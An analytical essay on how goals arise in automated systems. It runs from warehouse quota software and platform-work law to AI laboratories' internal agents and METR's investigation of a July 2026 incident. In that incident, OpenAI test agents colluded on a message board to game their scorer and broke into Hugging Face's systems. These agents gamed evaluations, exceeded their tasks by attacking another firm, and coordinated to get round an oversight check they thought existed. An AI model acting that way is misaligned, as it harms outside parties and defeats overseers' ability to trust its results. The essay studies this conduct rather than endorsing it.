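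Suppose a warehouse has 200 pickers and its software flags the slowest 5 per cent every week, so ten people receive a warning. If the cut-off is 90 items an hour and everybody then works 10 per cent faster, the cut-off rises to 99 and ten people still receive a warning. No manager asked for 99 items an hour, but it is a goal for the pickers because their jobs may depend on reaching it.

The software calculated this target but did not choose it. It would raise the cut-off even if faster work broke more items and lost the firm money, because it does not respond to the target's effects. Under the test Kenton and colleagues propose, that counts against calling it an agent. The people who decided to flag the slowest 5 per cent set the goal, even if they never worked out what it would lead to.

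A program that tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that yields the most undamaged items does choose a target because of its effects. If fast work started to cause breakages, the program would lower the cut-off. By choosing the cut-off, it sets a subgoal for the pickers, as the bakery controller did when it instructed the staff to limit returns. The table shows how the cases differ.

| How the target comes about | People's choice | Software's choice |
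|---|---|---|
| A manager enters 90 items an hour | The target | None |
| Software flags the slowest 5 per cent | The rule | None, as it only applies the rule |
| Software keeps whichever cut-off yields the most undamaged items | The measure of success | The target |
| Software decides whether to count breakages, speed or customer complaints | The purpose | The measure and the target |

A warehouse picker could hardly tell these cases apart, since each produces a number on a screen. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see how the software arrived at the number and what would make it change. None of the cases involves a final goal. But the table shows that a firm can move from one row to the next with a small change. Replacing a fixed percentage with a search for the best one may take a few lines of code, and perhaps nobody would think of it as giving the software more authority.

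### Human review in law

Legislators have mostly focused on the point at which software takes away someone's job. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which entered into force in December 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a digital platform. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

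Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Until a country does so, a rider there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The directive covers platforms such as Deliveroo and Uber but not ordinary employers, so a warehouse worker would have to rely on other laws.

California passed a law in September 2026 against dismissing workers by AI alone. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work. The dismissal at Andon Market would not have been a decision by AI alone, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

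A rule requiring human review does little if the review is cursory. The EU's general data protection law already restricted decisions made solely by software, and drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud relied on it in the Dutch courts. In April 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled for several of them, finding that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. If an employee has an hour to check 60 account closures recommended by software, that leaves one minute for each driver. The employee will probably confirm nearly all of them, and the firm can still say that a person decided.

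Even a careful reviewer may miss a fault in the choice of measure. Suppose a Deliveroo manager had reviewed the case of a rider who lost his place in the queue after a strike. The manager could have confirmed that the rider missed the shifts and that the software had added up his score correctly, but no check of an individual score would reveal that the measure itself was badly chosen. The directive partly addresses this problem. It requires platforms to tell workers which main parameters their systems use and how much weight each one has, and to inform and consult workers' representatives about important changes. These duties apply to the decisions at level 4, which a rule about dismissals does not cover.

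### Who directs research at AI laboratories

AI companies now use their own general systems for work that is much harder to reduce to a few quantities. In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development.

The word has a narrow meaning here. It comes from a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

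- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task, but people direct it closely.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without anyone's involvement.

"Leads" therefore describes how much of an assigned task Claude carries out. A researcher might ask it to find out why a training run uses too much memory and fix the fault. Claude would set many subgoals as it chose which files to read and which tests to run, but the researcher would have decided that memory was the problem worth solving. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. Even at AL5, the AI would be choosing problems for a company that already had a purpose, which is closer to level 4 than to level 5 on the bakery scale.

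Most of the rise in the share took place within half a year. It was below 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or AL4 by August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.

The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely people directed a task, and these records don't capture spoken instructions. If much of the direction is spoken, the index will overstate how often Claude led. It could also understate this where staff didn't write down what they had handed over. Claude models may also apply a different standard for what counts as leading than people would. Comparing their ratings with those of outside researchers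 who had watched the work would help to settle this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'.

Outsiders currently have few other ways to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up its own development, and that finding out takes evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily, which is too little to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

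Directing research also involves monitoring the work, not only setting priorities. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000 actions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passed about 50 on to people. People therefore now learn most of what they know about the agents' conduct through other AI systems. This arrangement is sensible, since people could not read everything themselves.

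The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company says it is on a path where AI keeps making research more efficient while people keep control of the research's direction. Whether people can keep that control depends partly on how much they still understand. If agents propose five projects, run the pilot studies and write the summaries, a research director who chooses among the five still sets priorities and makes a real choice, but much of the direction has come from the agents. This would be passive loss of control, and it would not show up in a percentage of tasks led or an assurance that people set priorities.

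### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Levine cites this attack as a case of agents taking up a goal supplied by another AI agent and not by a human. The fullest independent evidence is in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

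About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their goals developed in this order:

1. OpenAI gave each agent a cybersecurity task from a set called ExploitGym. The agent had to show that it could exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software. The instructions stated that any other approach would fail.
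2. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the designers of the set had not intended. Agents that realised this began looking for a way to get a passing score regardless.
3. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. On 8 July, one of them started a message board and asked others for help.
4. The next morning, that agent handed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. The successor assigned hundreds of pieces of work to other agents, mainly on ways to deceive the program that would score them.
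5. The founder of the board had meanwhile noticed data on Hugging Face that might be useful, and asked whether anyone could get access. Other agents took up the search.
6. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way in, hundreds of others left their own projects to join. Two agents that had played little part in the earlier steps became important coordinators.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

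### Who supplied which goal

METR's findings support the second half of Levine's claim. The transcripts contain no human request to attack Hugging Face, and the agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. The first half is too simple. One agent apparently began the search, but neither it nor its successor commanded the attack. The successor sent some assignments, then stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it seemed unconnected with the test. Some agents received orders from coordinators, while others read about a breakthrough on the board and changed projects by themselves. More accurately, the aim spread among the agents, and several of them developed it along the way.

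Attacking Hugging Face also served a goal that OpenAI had supplied, getting a passing score, so it was a subgoal. The agents were looking for data there that could help them pass. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were after the test answers. METR, which had more evidence, concluded that learning how the scoring program worked seemed to be the stronger motive.

OpenAI has described the agents' conduct in two ways that seem to conflict. Its early account, as quoted by Fortune, said they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right if the score is distinguished from what it was meant to measure. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit certain weaknesses, and used the score as a proxy for that ability.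 Agents that obtained the score by deception would have done what the evaluation rewarded, but their score would no longer have measured that ability.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer accepted, but they did not rely on this. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a model would read their transcripts to see how they got the answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents did not need to deceive anyone in the way they imagined. Much of their collective effort, including the attack, went into getting round this nonexistent check.

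This is much stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than the simulated vending machines. The agents had bounded tasks with limited budgets, but they still sought access to other people's computers because it might help. Most were copies of one model, and they had similar tasks and a shared place to write. Drexler expected these conditions to make collusion easier.

Some of the agents' conduct on the board is harder to explain by their assigned goal. Agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give other agents useful information. One reasoned that it would not see the result itself and called the act altruistic. If an agent's goal was to pass its own task, it seems to have put a different goal first.

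The behaviour also has more ordinary explanations. Recruiters on the board looked for agents that had little to lose because they had almost used up their budgets or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. Another agent proposed one of these experiments and prepared to run it, but decided minutes before submitting its work that the risk to its own score was too high. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated a request from another agent much like one from a user. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the evidence does not show whether helping the group had become a final goal for any of the agents.

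CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's finding that the behaviour seen in July had already emerged in its research environment in May, and that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. One persuasive agent is therefore unlikely to have led 700 others astray. The others were probably disposed to look for such a board and use it, and the founder gave them the opportunity.

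The copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that read about the attack, judged it malicious and took no part. It ran under the same general conditions as the agents that joined, so the board's messages did not determine what an agent would do, but one refusal among hundreds of agents offers little protection.

The attack partly fits Critch's idea of a process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. The founder of the board passed on its work, and new coordinators appeared when a different project became important. The attack was less robust to losing many agents at once. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity dropped. METR does not know why they stopped. The agents had also found little of use by then, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining ones on 13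 July, so it is unclear whether they would have rebuilt the organisation.

METR's evidence covers only the period up to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. OpenAI could also redact confidential material, although METR states that it knows of no important omission beyond those it marks. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR's staff could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The broad sequence of events is well supported, because messages on the board can be matched with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, but the account of why particular agents joined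 is less certain.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and the company plans to monitor its research agents' reasoning more closely. Monitoring might have stopped the attack, but it would not by itself teach an agent whose requests to accept.

On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and another raised the concern that anybody could post under any name. Some agents then began to sign their most important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of that day. The signatures let other agents check which agent had sent an order, but not whether a person had authorised it. METR also found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.
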